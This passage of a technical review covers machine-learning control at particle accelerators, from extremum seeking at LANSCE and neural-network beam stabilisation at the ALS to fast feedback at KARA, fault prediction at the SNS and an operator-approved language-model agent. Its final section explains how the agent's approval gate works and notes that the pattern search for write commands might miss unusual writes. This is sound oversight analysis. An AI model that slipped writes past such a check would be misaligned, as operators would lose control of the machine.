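| 4 | (3, 1) | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | Slower approach to the limit |
| 0 | (0, 1) | Movement along the limit |
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | Return to the safe region |

On a real machine, nobody knows these gradients. The controller therefore measures h as well and estimates its average η_h and gradient G_h in the same way as for the cost. The complete update is

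dθ̂/dt = kω_f (−G_J + A G_h)

A = min(1/|G_h|², 10⁴) max(G_J · G_h − cη_h, 0)

The cap of 10⁴ keeps the correction from becoming enormous when the estimated safety gradient is close to zero.

### Two simulations and a test on three magnets

Williams and colleagues applied the method to two simulated beam lines and a real one at LANSCE. The low-energy line carries negative hydrogen ions at 750 keV from the source to the linac, and the other line takes 800 MeV protons to a radiography experiment.

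| Beam line | Magnets | a | k | Aim | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography, simulated | 4 quadrupoles | 0.005 | 0.04 | A 2.5 cm round spot | 80% of beam survives |
| Low-energy, simulated | 6 quadrupoles | 0.1 | 0.05 | Smallest beam entering the linac | 80% of beam survives |
| Low-energy, real | 3 steering magnets | 0.1 | 0.03 | Most current downstream | 0.5 mA on a collimator |

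In both simulations ω_f was 10, and the oscillation frequencies were prime numbers starting at 5. The radiography test ran for 2,500 steps from each of 100 random starting points. Ordinary extremum seeking generally came closer to the desired spot but sometimes lost far more beam. The paper reports that every safe run ended with about 20 per cent or more of the beam remaining. This is probably a slip for 20 per cent lost, since the limit in its equations is 80 per cent remaining. The simulation could not calculate losses, so the researchers added a loss formula that was not based on data.

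In the low-energy simulation, they compared the filter with the usual method of adding a weighted penalty for lost beam to the cost function. A weight of about 0.07 would have worked as well as the filter, but finding it would have taken trial and error, and some other weights led to unsafe settings. Changing c in the filter affected only how fast the settings approached the limit.

For the test on the real line, operators tuned the steering magnets by hand, and the researchers then deliberately detuned them. The controller restored the earlier condition, with 1.8 milliamperes downstream and close to 0.5 milliamperes hitting the collimator. This was a single run that began beyond the limit, so it tested recovery more than avoidance. The error was also sudden, whereas the main argument for the method is that it can follow slow drift. The ions in this line have about a thousandth of their final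 energy, so the risk was much lower than at the far end of the linac.

### "Practical safety" and the cost of the oscillation

The safety theorem gives this bound:

h(θ(t)) ≥ h(θ(t₀)) e^(−ckω_f(t−t₀)) + O(δ)

The first term is the slowly shrinking margin described earlier. The second is an error of order δ, which may be negative, so the controller can slightly cross the limit at any time. For any bounded set of starting conditions, engineers can make δ as small as they like by choosing small enough values of a, ω_f and k. Williams and colleagues call this guarantee *practical safety*.

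The theorem guarantees that suitable values exist, but how small they must be depends on the unknown cost and safety functions. At LANSCE, the researchers chose k by raising it from zero until the results were good enough. They therefore had no proven bound on the size of a violation, and neither do users of safe Bayesian optimisation who pick β by rule of thumb. The theorem also treats the cost and the safety measure as fixed functions of the settings, although the paper describes both as changing with time. Engineers would have to show separately that the machine drifts slowly enough for the estimates to keep up.

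A margin can absorb small violations. If a signal must stay above 0.5, the researchers suggest setting the limit at 0.6, as long as the oscillation and other brief disturbances cannot move the signal by more than 0.1. They also assume that a separate system, like the one at LANSCE, will shut off the beam after a large violation.

The oscillation uses up part of this margin. If h changes by 2 for each unit of a magnet's setting, a swing of a = 0.1 moves h by 0.2 either way, and three such magnets can move it by 0.6 when their peaks coincide. The oscillation also keeps the settings from staying at the optimum. If the software is minimizing (θ − 2)², a magnet swinging by 0.1 around its best value gives an average of a²/2, or 0.005, instead of zero. Halving the swing cuts this average to a quarter, but it also halves the signal from which the software estimates the slope, so noise affects the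 estimate more.

The software at LANSCE averaged ten readings at a time because the readings were noisy. A brief loss on one pulse could therefore exceed the limit without the filter responding properly. The method also needs time to start, so the researchers let the magnets oscillate for one to three periods before allowing any correction.

### Moving undulators at the Advanced Light Source

At the Advanced Light Source, users cause much of the disturbance. They adjust the undulators to get the X-rays they need, changing the vertical gap between the magnets or sliding rows of magnets sideways. Each movement alters the field slightly and changes the height of the electron beam. One of the ring's X-ray microscopes builds up an image pixel by pixel over about five minutes, so a change in beam height during a scan appears as a light or dark band.

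Staff had been correcting these changes with lookup tables, which list the magnet settings that compensate for each undulator position. Recording a table for one of the more complex undulators takes about eight hours, and there is time for this only once or twice a year. In *First Attempts at Applying Machine Learning to ALS Storage Ring Stabilization*, Leemann, Amstutz and colleagues point out that the machine drifts even during the recording. The tables also assume that the effects of different undulators simply add up.

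In *Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Model-Independent Stabilization of Source Properties* (2019), Leemann, Liu and colleagues added a neural network that predicts the beam's height from the undulators' gaps and sideways positions and from the *dispersion-wave parameter*. This parameter scales a fixed pattern of changes to 32 skew quadrupoles, magnets that couple horizontal and vertical motion. Operators already used this pattern to make the beam taller, which makes it last longer.

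At each step, the software used the network to predict the height for 100 values of the parameter between −0.06 and 0.06, then applied the value whose predicted height was closest to the target. This is *feed-forward* control, which acts on a predicted disturbance instead of measuring its effect first. Even a very wrong prediction could change only this parameter, and only within that narrow range.

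With the correction on, the RMS variation in height fell from 1.5 to 0.2 micrometres. Brightness variation in the microscope's images fell from 3.2 to 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent when no undulator moved. The microscope results are the better evidence, because the training data came from a camera at a different point in the ring.

To keep up with drift, Leemann and colleagues retrained the network on its original data plus a sample from three days of user operation. The retraining took 15 minutes. Before putting the new network in control, they checked that it predicted the measured heights better than the old one.

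### From demonstration to daily operation

Hellert, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Application of deep learning methods for beam size control during user operation*, report that upkeep and the complexity of daily operation had prevented sustained use of the 2019 system. They built a replacement, which has run during user operation since autumn 2023.

The new network receives only the 27 undulator parameters, because measurements over about a month had shown that the dispersion-wave parameter (DWP) has a simple effect:

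height = σ₀(u) + σ₁ × DWP

Here u stands for the undulator settings, σ₀(u) for the height without correction, and σ₁ for a constant that staff measure from time to time. The network predicts how much a movement will change σ₀, and the software divides that change by σ₁ to find the correction. The equation ignores hysteresis, which shifted the height by about 0.15 micrometres in tests, half the measurement noise.

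Collecting training data was the hardest part. During a 12-hour session, a script moved the undulators far more than users normally do. The undulator drives sometimes tripped and stayed stuck for hours before an operator noticed. Magnet power supplies also tripped because damaged insulation on a coil caused a fault at an extreme undulator position. The network trained on these data had an average error of 0.58 micrometres on new data. Reaching the noise level of 0.3 micrometres would have required roughly 50 hours of machine time.

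The software keeps adjusting the network during operation, usually more than once a second, using only about the last two minutes of data. It starts each adjustment from the original network, not the latest version, so errors cannot build up across updates. A camera fault can mislead the network, but the false readings leave the data after about two minutes.

Over two months, the average RMS variation was 0.32 micrometres, barely above the noise. The beam went down 12 times, and each time the correction switched itself off and later resumed without help. The correction can act only while certain conditions hold, including a minimum beam current and working magnet supplies. Operators can override any or all of these conditions. Berkeley Lab, which runs the ring, says the system is integrated into the control framework, and a 2024 conference abstract by Hellert describes its routine use under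 operators' supervision.

The continual updates probably helped mainly by filling gaps in the training data, and may have done little to correct for drift. Hellert and colleagues applied the original network to records from the previous year and found roughly the same accuracy, although those records were poorly synchronised, so the test is weak.

The network's advantage over ordinary feedback, which measures the height and corrects errors afterwards, was also modest in some tests. When one undulator moved rapidly back and forth, the variation was 1.04 micrometres without correction, 0.51 with the best feedback setting and 0.44 with the network. When the undulators cycled through typical positions, well-adjusted feedback did about as well as the network.

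### Detecting drift and avoiding forgetting

*Continual learning* means updating a model as conditions change while preserving what it learned before. Without special measures, training on new data can destroy a network's accuracy on old conditions, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The Advanced Light Source avoids this by keeping the original network and discarding each updated version. That works because the network only has to be accurate for current conditions. But a machine that switches repeatedly between several beams needs a model that stays accurate for the earlier ones.

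A statistical test can detect drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data. This can trigger unnecessary retraining when the inputs have changed but the model is still accurate, and it can miss concept drift. Monitoring the model's prediction errors is more direct, but it requires the correct answer to be available later. If a model stops the beam because it predicts a fault, nobody can tell whether the fault would have occurred. The Advanced Light Source had a milder version of this problem, because its camera records only the corrected beam. The software has to subtract its own correction, σ₁ × DWP, to work out what the network should have predicted.

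Rajput and colleagues review several ways to limit forgetting. *Experience replay* mixes stored data from earlier conditions into the new training set, which takes storage and computing time. *Elastic weight consolidation* needs no old data. It adds a penalty to the training error:

error on new data + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The wᵢ are the network's adjustable numbers, wᵢ* are their values before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how important each one was for the earlier task. A larger λ preserves more of what the network learned earlier but makes it slower to adapt. Other methods reserve separate parts of a network for separate conditions, so the software must identify when one condition ends and another begins. That point is clear when operators change the beam energy, but slow drift has no such boundary.

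After enough unrecorded drift, old data can be wrong even when the machine returns to the same settings, so Rajput and colleagues suggest discarding such data in some applications. For online control, they recommend either meta-learning, the approach tested in simulation for AWAKE, or continuous updates combined with a penalty like the one above.

### A new controller after every update

Rajput and colleagues recommend testing an updated model on stored data from both old and new conditions, then running it in *shadow mode*, in which it receives live readings but its outputs have no effect. The updated model replaces the old one if it performs better. Until then, nobody can rely on either model, a period they call "ML downtime". More thorough testing makes this period longer, and the machine may drift again in the meantime.

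Shadow mode is a good test for a model that only makes predictions, but a weaker one for a controller, because the readings reflect the old controller's actions. For example, a new policy might overcorrect, so that each correction causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Its individual outputs could look reasonable in shadow mode, and the growing swings would appear only once it controlled the beam.

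The Advanced Light Source does not test each update. At one update per second, the 760 hours of operation that Hellert and colleagues analysed would produce about 2.7 million networks. A laboratory that approves software changes before use could approve the update procedure and the limits on its output, but not each network. Skipping individual tests is acceptable at the Advanced Light Source because a bad network mostly makes the beam slightly too tall or too flat. It would be much harder to justify for magnets that could steer a high-power beam into the pipe.

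Similar updating may spread to faster and more complex tasks. *Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Orbit Feedback Control in NSLS-II Storage Ring* (Dong, Tian and Sun, 2026) proposes a controller for the beam's path around an electron ring at Brookhaven, in New York State. The controller would keep learning a model of the ring during operation to track its drift. The alternative is to train a policy on many versions of the machine and then keep it fixed, as at ARES. Anzalone finds that such policies lose accuracy more gradually than conventional controllers when the machine degrades. Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly, but only against the kinds of drift they anticipate.

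### Retraining compared with measurement alone

Williams and colleagues argue that neural networks, Gaussian processes and reinforcement-learning policies all need new data when the machine changes, while extremum seeking can continue without it. Its rule never changes, so there is no new controller to approve and no earlier training to lose. But its behaviour can still change with the machine. If the beam becomes more sensitive to a magnet, the same oscillation causes larger losses, and a previously stable value of k may become unstable.

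The larger drawback is that extremum seeking is slow. It can respond only after a disturbance has affected the beam, and it needs many readings to estimate a slope. In the radiography simulation, one oscillation took between about 40 and 105 steps, depending on the magnet, or 4 to 10 seconds at the ten readings a second recorded at the Advanced Light Source. An undulator can move several millimetres in one second, so the beam would change size before the method found the right correction. A network can act at once because it has learned how each movement affects the beam.

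Both approaches depend on accurate measurements. If the beam-height camera drifts, the network learns the error, and extremum seeking steers the machine towards a false optimum. Neither approach can detect the drift without a second instrument, such as the microscope that Leemann and colleagues used.

Engineers can also combine the two, using a network for the large, predictable changes and extremum seeking for the remaining error. Williams and colleagues cite work that used this approach to shape short electron bunches at the Linac Coherent Light Source. The network then needs retraining less often because extremum seeking corrects small errors as they develop, but the beam still has to tolerate the oscillation.

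## Decisions too fast for a person: KARA, the Fermilab Booster and the Spallation Neutron Source

The beam-size correction at the Advanced Light Source acts too often for an operator to approve each change, but its mistakes are mild enough to leave time to switch it off. Some accelerator decisions leave no such time. In the half second that a quick operator takes to react, an electron bunch circles the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe about 1.35 million times, the magnets of Fermilab's Booster complete seven cycles, and the Spallation Neutron Source fires 30 pulses. Researchers have developed machine-learning systems for all three machines, but only the one at KARA is known to have acted on a real beam.

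### Damping an oscillation at KARA

When new electrons enter KARA, strong magnets called kickers briefly push the stored beam aside so that the two can merge. Once the kickers switch off, the displaced bunches swing from side to side around their proper path, a motion called a *betatron oscillation*. A conventional feedback system damps this motion by measuring a bunch's position on every turn and giving the bunch a small push. In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) instead used a policy for this task that learned on the real beam.

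The policy receives the bunch's horizontal position on its last eight turns. It uses eight because the readings are noisy; without noise, two would be enough to show where the bunch is and which way it is moving. The action is the strength of the next push, and the reward is a penalty that grows with the bunch's distance from the proper path.

The conventional controller is a filter that multiplies recent positions x by fixed coefficients and adds them up:

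push = Σᵢ cᵢ x(t − i)

The policy is a small neural network that starts with several sums of this kind:

push = Σⱼ wⱼ max(0, Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ x(t − i) + bⱼ) + d

The best version of the network computes 12 sums, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest. The filter's push always doubles when an oscillation doubles in size, whereas the network can respond differently to large and small oscillations.

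Timing matters as much as the formula. A bunch completes a turn in 0.37 microseconds, and a monitor at one point on the ring records about 700,000 swings a second. Two turns is about half a swing, so a push that arrives two turns late acts in almost exactly the wrong direction and makes the oscillation grow. An ordinary computer's delays vary too much, so the team used a chip that combines programmable logic with units designed for fast multiplication. The delay from measurement to push is 2.8 microseconds, or more than seven turns, but it is steady, so the policy can learn to allow for it.

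Only the policy runs on the chip. It acts for 2,048 turns, or less than a millisecond, while the chip records every observation and push. A computer in the control room then calculates the rewards, updates the policy with PPO and loads the new version onto the chip.

A hundred of these rounds took 260 seconds, but the policy was acting on the beam for only 0.076 seconds. The rest was spent transferring data, computing updates and waiting for the kickers, which fire once a second. The rounds contained about 200,000 actions, which would take 12 days at AWAKE's pace, so KARA's speed makes it practical to use an algorithm that needs as much data as PPO. Training in a simple simulation was still quicker, at 137 seconds, so direct training would save time only where the beam is harder to simulate.

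The random policies made the oscillation grow before training, but after it every version damped the oscillation faster than the conventional filter did. It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain against a freshly adjusted filter, because experts usually tune the filter's coefficients by hand and its performance varied with the beam current. Scomparin and colleagues repeated the training as the current fell by 20 per cent and got similar results each time. This shows that the training is reliable, but it is weaker evidence about whether a policy trained at one current would work at another.

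The main safeguard was limiting each burst to 2,048 turns, which the team chose so that even a bad policy would not have time to lose the beam. A counter on the chip can enforce such a limit. The policy's pushes were also orders of magnitude weaker than those of the injection kickers. A policy in continuous control would need a different safeguard, such as a circuit that returns control to the filter when the oscillation grows.

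The approach may also not extend easily to more complicated motion. Santamaria Garcia and colleagues report that simple networks proved limited when the group tried the same platform on the microbunching instability, a rapidly changing disturbance inside the bunch that the instruments measure only partly.

### A magnet regulator trained on one day of records

The Booster at Fermilab, near Chicago, accelerates protons from 400 MeV to 8 GeV 15 times a second. The current in its main magnets has to rise and fall in step with the protons' energy. Temperature, the mains frequency and the power supplies of neighbouring accelerators all disturb this current. An error at the lowest point of the cycle, when the protons enter, causes beam loss.

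The existing regulator measures this error after each cycle and corrects the next one by

−αe − β

Here e is ten times the error in amperes, α is typically 0.085, and β is a running total that grows by 0.000075e each cycle. At the minimum current of about 103 amperes, an error of 0.1 per cent is about 0.1 amperes, so e is 1 and the first correction is about −0.085 amperes. The regulator keeps errors to roughly 0.1 per cent. A stronger response would reduce them further but make the system less stable.

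In *Real-time Artificial Intelligence for Accelerator Control* (2020), St. John, Herwig and colleagues aimed for a tenfold improvement. Their policy also receives the mains frequency and two readings of the current in the neighbouring Main Injector, so in principle it can allow for a disturbance before the full error appears. After each cycle, it would leave the minimum-current setting alone or move it up or down by one of three small amounts, without the existing regulator's input.

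The policy trained on a surrogate model, which predicts the next error from the last ten seconds of five signals. The surrogate learned from 250,000 cycles recorded on 10 March 2020, about four and a half hours of operation. Its predictions matched the records closely, but St. John and colleagues gave it real readings as inputs at every step of this comparison. The policy trained in episodes of 50 steps, five times as long as the artificial episodes at FERMI, so prediction errors had more time to accumulate.

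The records also contain little evidence of what the magnets would do under a controller that chose differently, because the existing regulator calculated almost every setting in them from the error. St. John and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning can work here without an independent, high-quality simulator. They trained the policy on a stretch of only 4,000 cycles, less than five minutes, from the data used to build the surrogate, so that the surrogate would respond reliably. The policy therefore improved under the conditions that the surrogate modelled best.

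The other half of the project put a trained policy on a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture and that produces each answer in a predictable time. St. John and colleagues call this the first machine-learning control algorithm on such a chip for Fermilab's accelerators. They tested the hardware on a bench and evaluated the policy's control using the surrogate. The real Booster supplied the training data, but the policy did not regulate its magnets.

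*Developing Robust Digital Twins and Reinforcement Learning for Accelerator Control Systems* (2021) describes further offline development, including more careful validation of the surrogate model. *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators* (2022) adds uncertainty estimates to the surrogate's predictions. *FastML Science Benchmarks* (2022) makes the task a public benchmark in which a controller must respond within 5 milliseconds. As of Anzalone's 2026 survey, the controller had run on the bench but not in the Booster's operating loop.

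### Predicting a faulty pulse at the Spallation Neutron Source

The Spallation Neutron Source (SNS) at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, fires protons at a vessel of liquid mercury to produce neutrons for materials research. In 2021 its beam power was 1.4 megawatts, or about 23 kilojoules in each of its 60 pulses a second. When equipment fails, part of a pulse can strike the superconducting section of the linear accelerator and degrade its cavities. A *differential current monitor* compares the beam current before and after this section. If too much current is missing, it triggers the machine protection system, which cuts the pulse short.

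By then, some of the beam has already hit the machine. Blokland, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty aware anomaly detection to predict errant beam pulses*, looked for signs of trouble in the previous pulse. A warning then would leave just under 17 milliseconds to hold back the next pulse, and their model needed 2 to 4 milliseconds on a recent processor.

They used a *Siamese network*, which compares two inputs by passing both through identical copies of the same network. Here the inputs are 0.1-millisecond stretches of the beam current from two pulses, one of them known to be normal. The output d should be near 0 if both pulses are normal and near 1 if the second came just before a fault. Training minimises

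2(1 − y)d² + y max(1 − d, 0)²

where y is 0 for two normal pulses and 1 for a mixed pair. An output of 0.3 costs 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 for two normal pulses and 0.7² = 0.49 for a mixed pair. The network learns from comparisons, which should help it notice a kind of fault that was missing from its training.

To measure uncertainty, Blokland and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which compares the network's internal representation of a pulse with those from training. They trained this version on faults that cut a pulse short without serious losses and tested it on faults that did cause serious losses. The uncertainty was higher for the unfamiliar faults. Someone still has to decide beforehand whether an uncertain alarm should stop the beam.

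The models detected more than 60 per cent of the familiar faults and more than 45 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, with false alarms on no more than 0.05 per cent of normal pulses. The false-alarm figure rests on little evidence, because 0.05 per cent of the roughly 12,000 pairs of normal pulses in the test set is only six pairs. The pairs were also not independent, since each normal pulse appeared in about 15 of them. *Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2023) reports a detection rate of more than 40 per cent for both types of fault at a false-alarm rate below 0.5 per cent, a limit ten times higher.

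### What false alarms cost at 60 pulses a second

At 60 pulses a second, the SNS fires 5,184,000 pulses in a full day of operation, so even a low error rate per pulse produces many errors a day. Each stop holds back the beam for at least four pulses.

| False-alarm rate | Needless stops a day | Average interval | Beam lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25,920 | 3 seconds | 2% |
| 0.1% | 5,184 | 17 seconds | 0.4% |
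| 0.05% | 2,592 | 33 seconds | 0.2% |

The faults themselves are rare. In March 2021 there were about five a day with serious losses in the superconducting linac. A model that caught half of them would produce two or three correct alarms a day among about 2,600, even at the lowest rate in the table. The share of alarms that are correct, called the *precision*, is

Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p))

where D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the proportion of pulses that precede a fault. With D = 0.5, F = 0.0005 and p = 5/5,184,000, the precision is about 0.001. Blokland and colleagues give it as 0.999, which would be right only if half of all pulses preceded a fault. Counting the 200 or so daily faults that merely shortened a pulse raises the precision to about 4 per cent.

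Low precision is tolerable if a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fault. At the SNS, a serious beam loss stopped the beam for an average of 9 seconds, and returning to full power took another 30 seconds, so five a day meant about 11,700 lost pulses. (The paper gives 309,000 pulses a day, but that figure fits the whole month.) Preventing half of these beam losses would save about 5,850 pulses a day, but false alarms at a rate of 0.05 per cent would lose 10,368. To save beam time on these figures alone, the model would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.028 per cent.

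Blokland and colleagues accept the net loss because serious faults can do more than interrupt the beam. After one in July 2021, recovery took about an hour, and staff had to run some cavities at lower strength. The trade-off also depends on an automatic restart. If an operator had to clear every alarm and each took 39 seconds, clearing one day's 2,592 false alarms would take 28 hours.

### Whether the models have stopped the beam

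The live trial came in 2022. *Online Machine Learning Version of the SNS Differential Beam Current Monitor*, by Blokland, Brown and colleagues, describes a duplicate of the current monitor that ran the models during operation without affecting the real abort system. One model, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. It ran on an FPGA and produced its answer less than a microsecond after receiving 0.1 milliseconds of data, fast enough to stop the same pulse. The Siamese network could finish before the next pulse.

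The models detected faulty pulses, but the results were "not good enough to execute an abort during operations". They also marked the beam as abnormal when it ran at one pulse a second instead of 60, although nothing was wrong. The training data and the reference pulses were old, so drift may explain part of the poor performance.

The SNS group has since worked on that problem. *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators* (2023) gives the models the machine's settings as well as the beam current, using data from eight configurations. Rajput, Schram and colleagues report in *Towards Continual Machine Learning for Particle Accelerators* that this raised detection by about 40 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. But the training data cannot include every future configuration, and the settings do not show unrecorded drift.

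Rajput and colleagues therefore tested experience replay on 14 configurations in sequence. A model trained with replay stayed accurate on the earlier configurations, while one trained only on new data became less accurate. They measured how well the model reproduced normal pulses, not how many faults it predicted. Their 2025 paper lists operational use as future work, and Kasparian, Rajput and colleagues (2025) describe further development using added beam-phase measurements. None of these publications reports a stop triggered by a model, though there may have been an unpublished trial.

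The duplicate monitor cannot show whether holding back the next pulse after a sign of trouble would prevent a fault, because the equipment may fail anyway when the beam returns. Blokland and colleagues planned to test this by aborting some pulses.

### Adding a stop and removing one

At the SNS, the existing monitor would keep its own thresholds and its own connection to the machine protection system, and either the monitor or the model could stop the beam. The machine would be as well protected as before even if the model missed every fault, but too many alarms from the model would waste beam time.

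*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for SuperKEKB, where instruments record the movement of every bunch. A model trained to recognize patterns in these recordings could detect an instability before any particles were lost and abort the beam earlier than the loss monitors can.

A model that can cancel a stop is far more dangerous than one that can only trigger a stop. Suppose a conventional monitor misses one dangerous fault in 1,000. Adding a model that independently catches half of all faults reduces this to one in 2,000. If the model can instead cancel alarms it classifies as false, and it wrongly cancels 1 per cent of the genuine ones, the combined system misses about 11 in 1,000. Replacing the monitor with a model that detects 60 per cent of faults would raise this to 400 in 1,000.

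Staff may still want to suppress alarms after thousands of false ones, even though a similar decision contributed to the accident at TT40. Raising a conventional threshold because a model seems to catch faults earlier would also remove a stop, even if the model is not connected to the abort system.

Extra stops can also cause beam loss. After a shortened pulse at the SNS, the controller that powers the cavities adjusts for another short pulse and supplies too little power for a full one. The existing monitor prevents this adjustment by sending a signal after an abort, and a model that stopped the beam partway through a pulse would have to trigger the same signal. A second detector is also less useful here because both detectors depend on the same sensors, and a sensor fault can cause errors in both.

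The policies at KARA and the Booster replace a conventional controller, so their errors can create new faults that the underlying protection has to catch.

### Oversight before and after the decision

An operator can approve a language-model agent's script before it runs, but has no time to approve a push due in 2.8 microseconds. People have to decide beforehand what the controller may change, by how much and for how long. At KARA they chose the number of turns, at the Booster the seven permitted changes, and at the SNS a target for false alarms. Such limits stay the same when the network's weights change.

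Hardware has to protect the machine when those choices are wrong. *PIP-II Project Progress and Challenges* (2026) describes the protection system planned for a new Fermilab linac that will feed the Booster. The system must block the beam within 10 microseconds of detecting a fault, so that a full beam loss lasts no longer than 20 microseconds. At the linac's maximum power of 2 megawatts, this limits the energy lost to 40 joules. Two fast devices respond to every request to stop the beam. Two slower ones also act when an operator has to intervene before the beam can return, so the designers decide in advance which stops need a person's attention.

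An automatic fallback also needs planning. At the Booster, the obvious one is the existing regulator, which could take over if the error stayed above its usual 0.1 per cent for several cycles. But it would have to keep its running total β up to date while the policy was in control, or the switch could jolt the magnets. At the SNS, the fallback after an alarm is to hold back the beam for at least four pulses and then restart. The fault may still be there when the beam restarts, so after repeated alarms the beam should stay off until an operator has looked at them.

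A person can examine individual decisions only afterward, using whatever data the system saved. KARA's chip stores every observation and action for training, which also gives engineers a complete record of each burst. The SNS monitor keeps up to 25 pulses from before a fault, and the server used in the live trial could hold all pulses for about six hours. Nobody could study 2,592 false alarms a day one by one, so reviewers would mostly follow trends. Blokland and colleagues suggest comparing new pulses known to be normal with the normal pulses used in training. If the difference grows, the model needs retraining, and staff can learn this before the model misses a fault.

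## A language-model agent that asks for approval: the Advanced Light Source

The Accelerator Assistant at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) works slowly enough for a person to read its instructions before they reach the machine. Hellert and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to run a multi-stage physics experiment on a working synchrotron light source. Staff use it through a web page or a command line, from the control room or remotely. Because it writes new code for each request, the laboratory requires an operator to approve any code that would change a setting.

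### From a request to a plan

In the published request, the user asked for the smallest and largest gap of every undulator over the last three days. The assistant was then to move each undulator from its largest gap to its smallest and back, measuring the vertical beam size along the way. The user specified 30 points across the range, a five-second wait after each new setpoint and five measurements at a rate of five per second. The user also asked for a plot showing any hysteresis, meaning that the beam size at a given gap depends on whether the undulator was opening or closing when it reached that gap.

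*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the assistant's underlying framework, which other laboratories can adapt to their own machines. In the first step, *task extraction*, a language model condenses the conversation into a short statement of the goal and its constraints, adding context from the user's stored history, documentation and databases. A model then judges, for each available tool, whether the task needs it. Only the descriptions of relevant tools go into the next prompt, so a laboratory can add tools without overloading the model.

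Next, the model writes a complete plan before the software calls any tool. Each step lists its inputs and the outputs that later steps will use. Many other agents choose each action based on the result of the previous one. Hellert and colleagues avoided this approach because such agents can stray from the goal, and an early mistake can spread with few natural points for a person to intervene. For the undulator request, the plan was to convert "last three days" into dates, find the channels, retrieve the archived gaps, calculate the ranges, run the scan and draw the plots. When plan review is on, the user can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

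An otherwise complete plan can leave out something the user asked for if task extraction lost it. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) documents this problem in an agent that sets up particle-collision simulations from plain-language requests. Some flawed requests reached the approval stage after the software had dropped parts of them, filled in defaults or reinterpreted them. A reviewer can detect this only by comparing the plan with the original request, because the plan doesn't show what is missing.

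### Finding the right channel

The software has to match phrases such as "ID gap" (the gap of an insertion device, such as an undulator) to the right process variables among more than 230,000. Their names follow inconsistent conventions that built up over 40 years, and many descriptions are missing or out of date. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that let the model query the channel database directly. The model sent many overlapping queries, and each request took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about a dollar. The answers were often reasonable, but the developers judged the method unsuitable for routine use.

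The current version searches about 10,000 key process variables, roughly 4 per cent of the total. A MATLAB toolkit already organises these by system, device family and type of signal. The model searches this structure through seven fixed functions, such as one that lists the device families in a system. Every result has to exist in the toolkit's records, so the model cannot return an invented channel, though it can still return the wrong one, such as a reading from a neighbouring device.

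The developers tested the search on 104 queries that they wrote with 15 accelerator physicists. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, its average accuracy was 93 per cent. Similar tools at other facilities scored between 90 and 97 per cent. If each search independently had a 93 per cent chance of being right, a request that needed three searches would get them all right about 80 per cent of the time. A wrong channel produces a misleading graph when a step only reads data, but it could move the wrong device when a step writes.

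### Writing and running the script

The assistant generates its Python code in three calls to a language model. The first outlines the script, the second defines the form of the results, and the third writes the minimum code needed to produce them. According to Hellert and colleagues, asking for finished code in one call can produce fragile and overcomplicated scripts. The undulator experiment needed separate scripts to calculate the ranges, run the scan and draw the plots.

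Before running a script, the software checks it for commands that write to the control system. If it finds any, the ALS version waits for an operator's approval. Scripts that only read data run in an environment with read-only access. Osprey can also compare requested values with limits set by the laboratory. After each run, it saves the code, results and logs so others can repeat the analysis or trace a figure to its source.

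The check for write commands determines whether a person must review the code. *Human Approval*, a page in Osprey's documentation, describes a search for known patterns, including the usual EPICS write commands. This search might miss code that writes to a channel in an unusual way. In the page's sample code, a script with no detected writes gets read-only status, so an undetected write should still fail if the environment actually lacks write permission.

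The scan visited 30 points in each direction, or about 60 setpoint changes and 300 readings per undulator. At about six seconds per point, scanning each undulator took at least six minutes, plus movement time. The whole measurement took about an hour, so it could have covered at most ten undulators and 600 setpoint changes. The plots showed no significant hysteresis.

### A hundredfold saving in preparation time

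Hellert and colleagues report that the assistant cut preparation from several hours to a few minutes, a saving of two orders of magnitude. A Berkeley Lab press release on EIN Presswire, *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators*, describes the setup as "100 times faster than humans alone". The Osprey paper puts the expert's work at "a couple of hours", which would make the saving smaller. The comparison relies on an estimate of how long such scripts usually take, and neither paper describes a timed trial.

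The measurement takes as long as before. Suppose preparation takes five hours by hand and three minutes with the assistant, and the measurement takes an hour. Preparation is then 100 times faster, but the whole experiment takes 63 minutes instead of six hours, which is about six times faster.

It is also unclear whether the few minutes include an operator's review of the plan and the code. A careful review could easily take longer than generating the script. The saving also comes from a single task, which the developers chose because it needs custom code but is too rare to justify a dedicated program. The agent would save much less time on routine work that already has its own software.

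### What a reviewer can catch

Approving every setpoint separately would be impractical. If an operator took five seconds to confirm each of 600 changes, the confirmations would add 50 minutes to an hour-long experiment. Approving the whole script is much quicker, but the operator has to anticipate everything it might do.

The plan is the best place to catch an otherwise reasonable request that comes at the wrong time. An operator would know, for example, that users are taking data and that moving every undulator would ruin their measurements. But the plan cannot show values that the software has not yet calculated, such as the range of each scan.

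Those values appear in the scan script. If an undulator's sensor had gone offline and the archive had recorded the gap as zero, the script would try to close that undulator completely. An operator who knew the usual range could spot the zero immediately, but only by checking the numbers as well as the structure of the code.

Omissions are harder to notice, because a reviewer who only checks that the script matches the request will miss anything the request left out. The published request leaves each undulator at its largest gap of the last three days, which may not be where its user had set it. It includes no instruction to restore the original gap, or for what to do if the beam is lost during the scan. Neither paper explains whether the generated script dealt with these cases.

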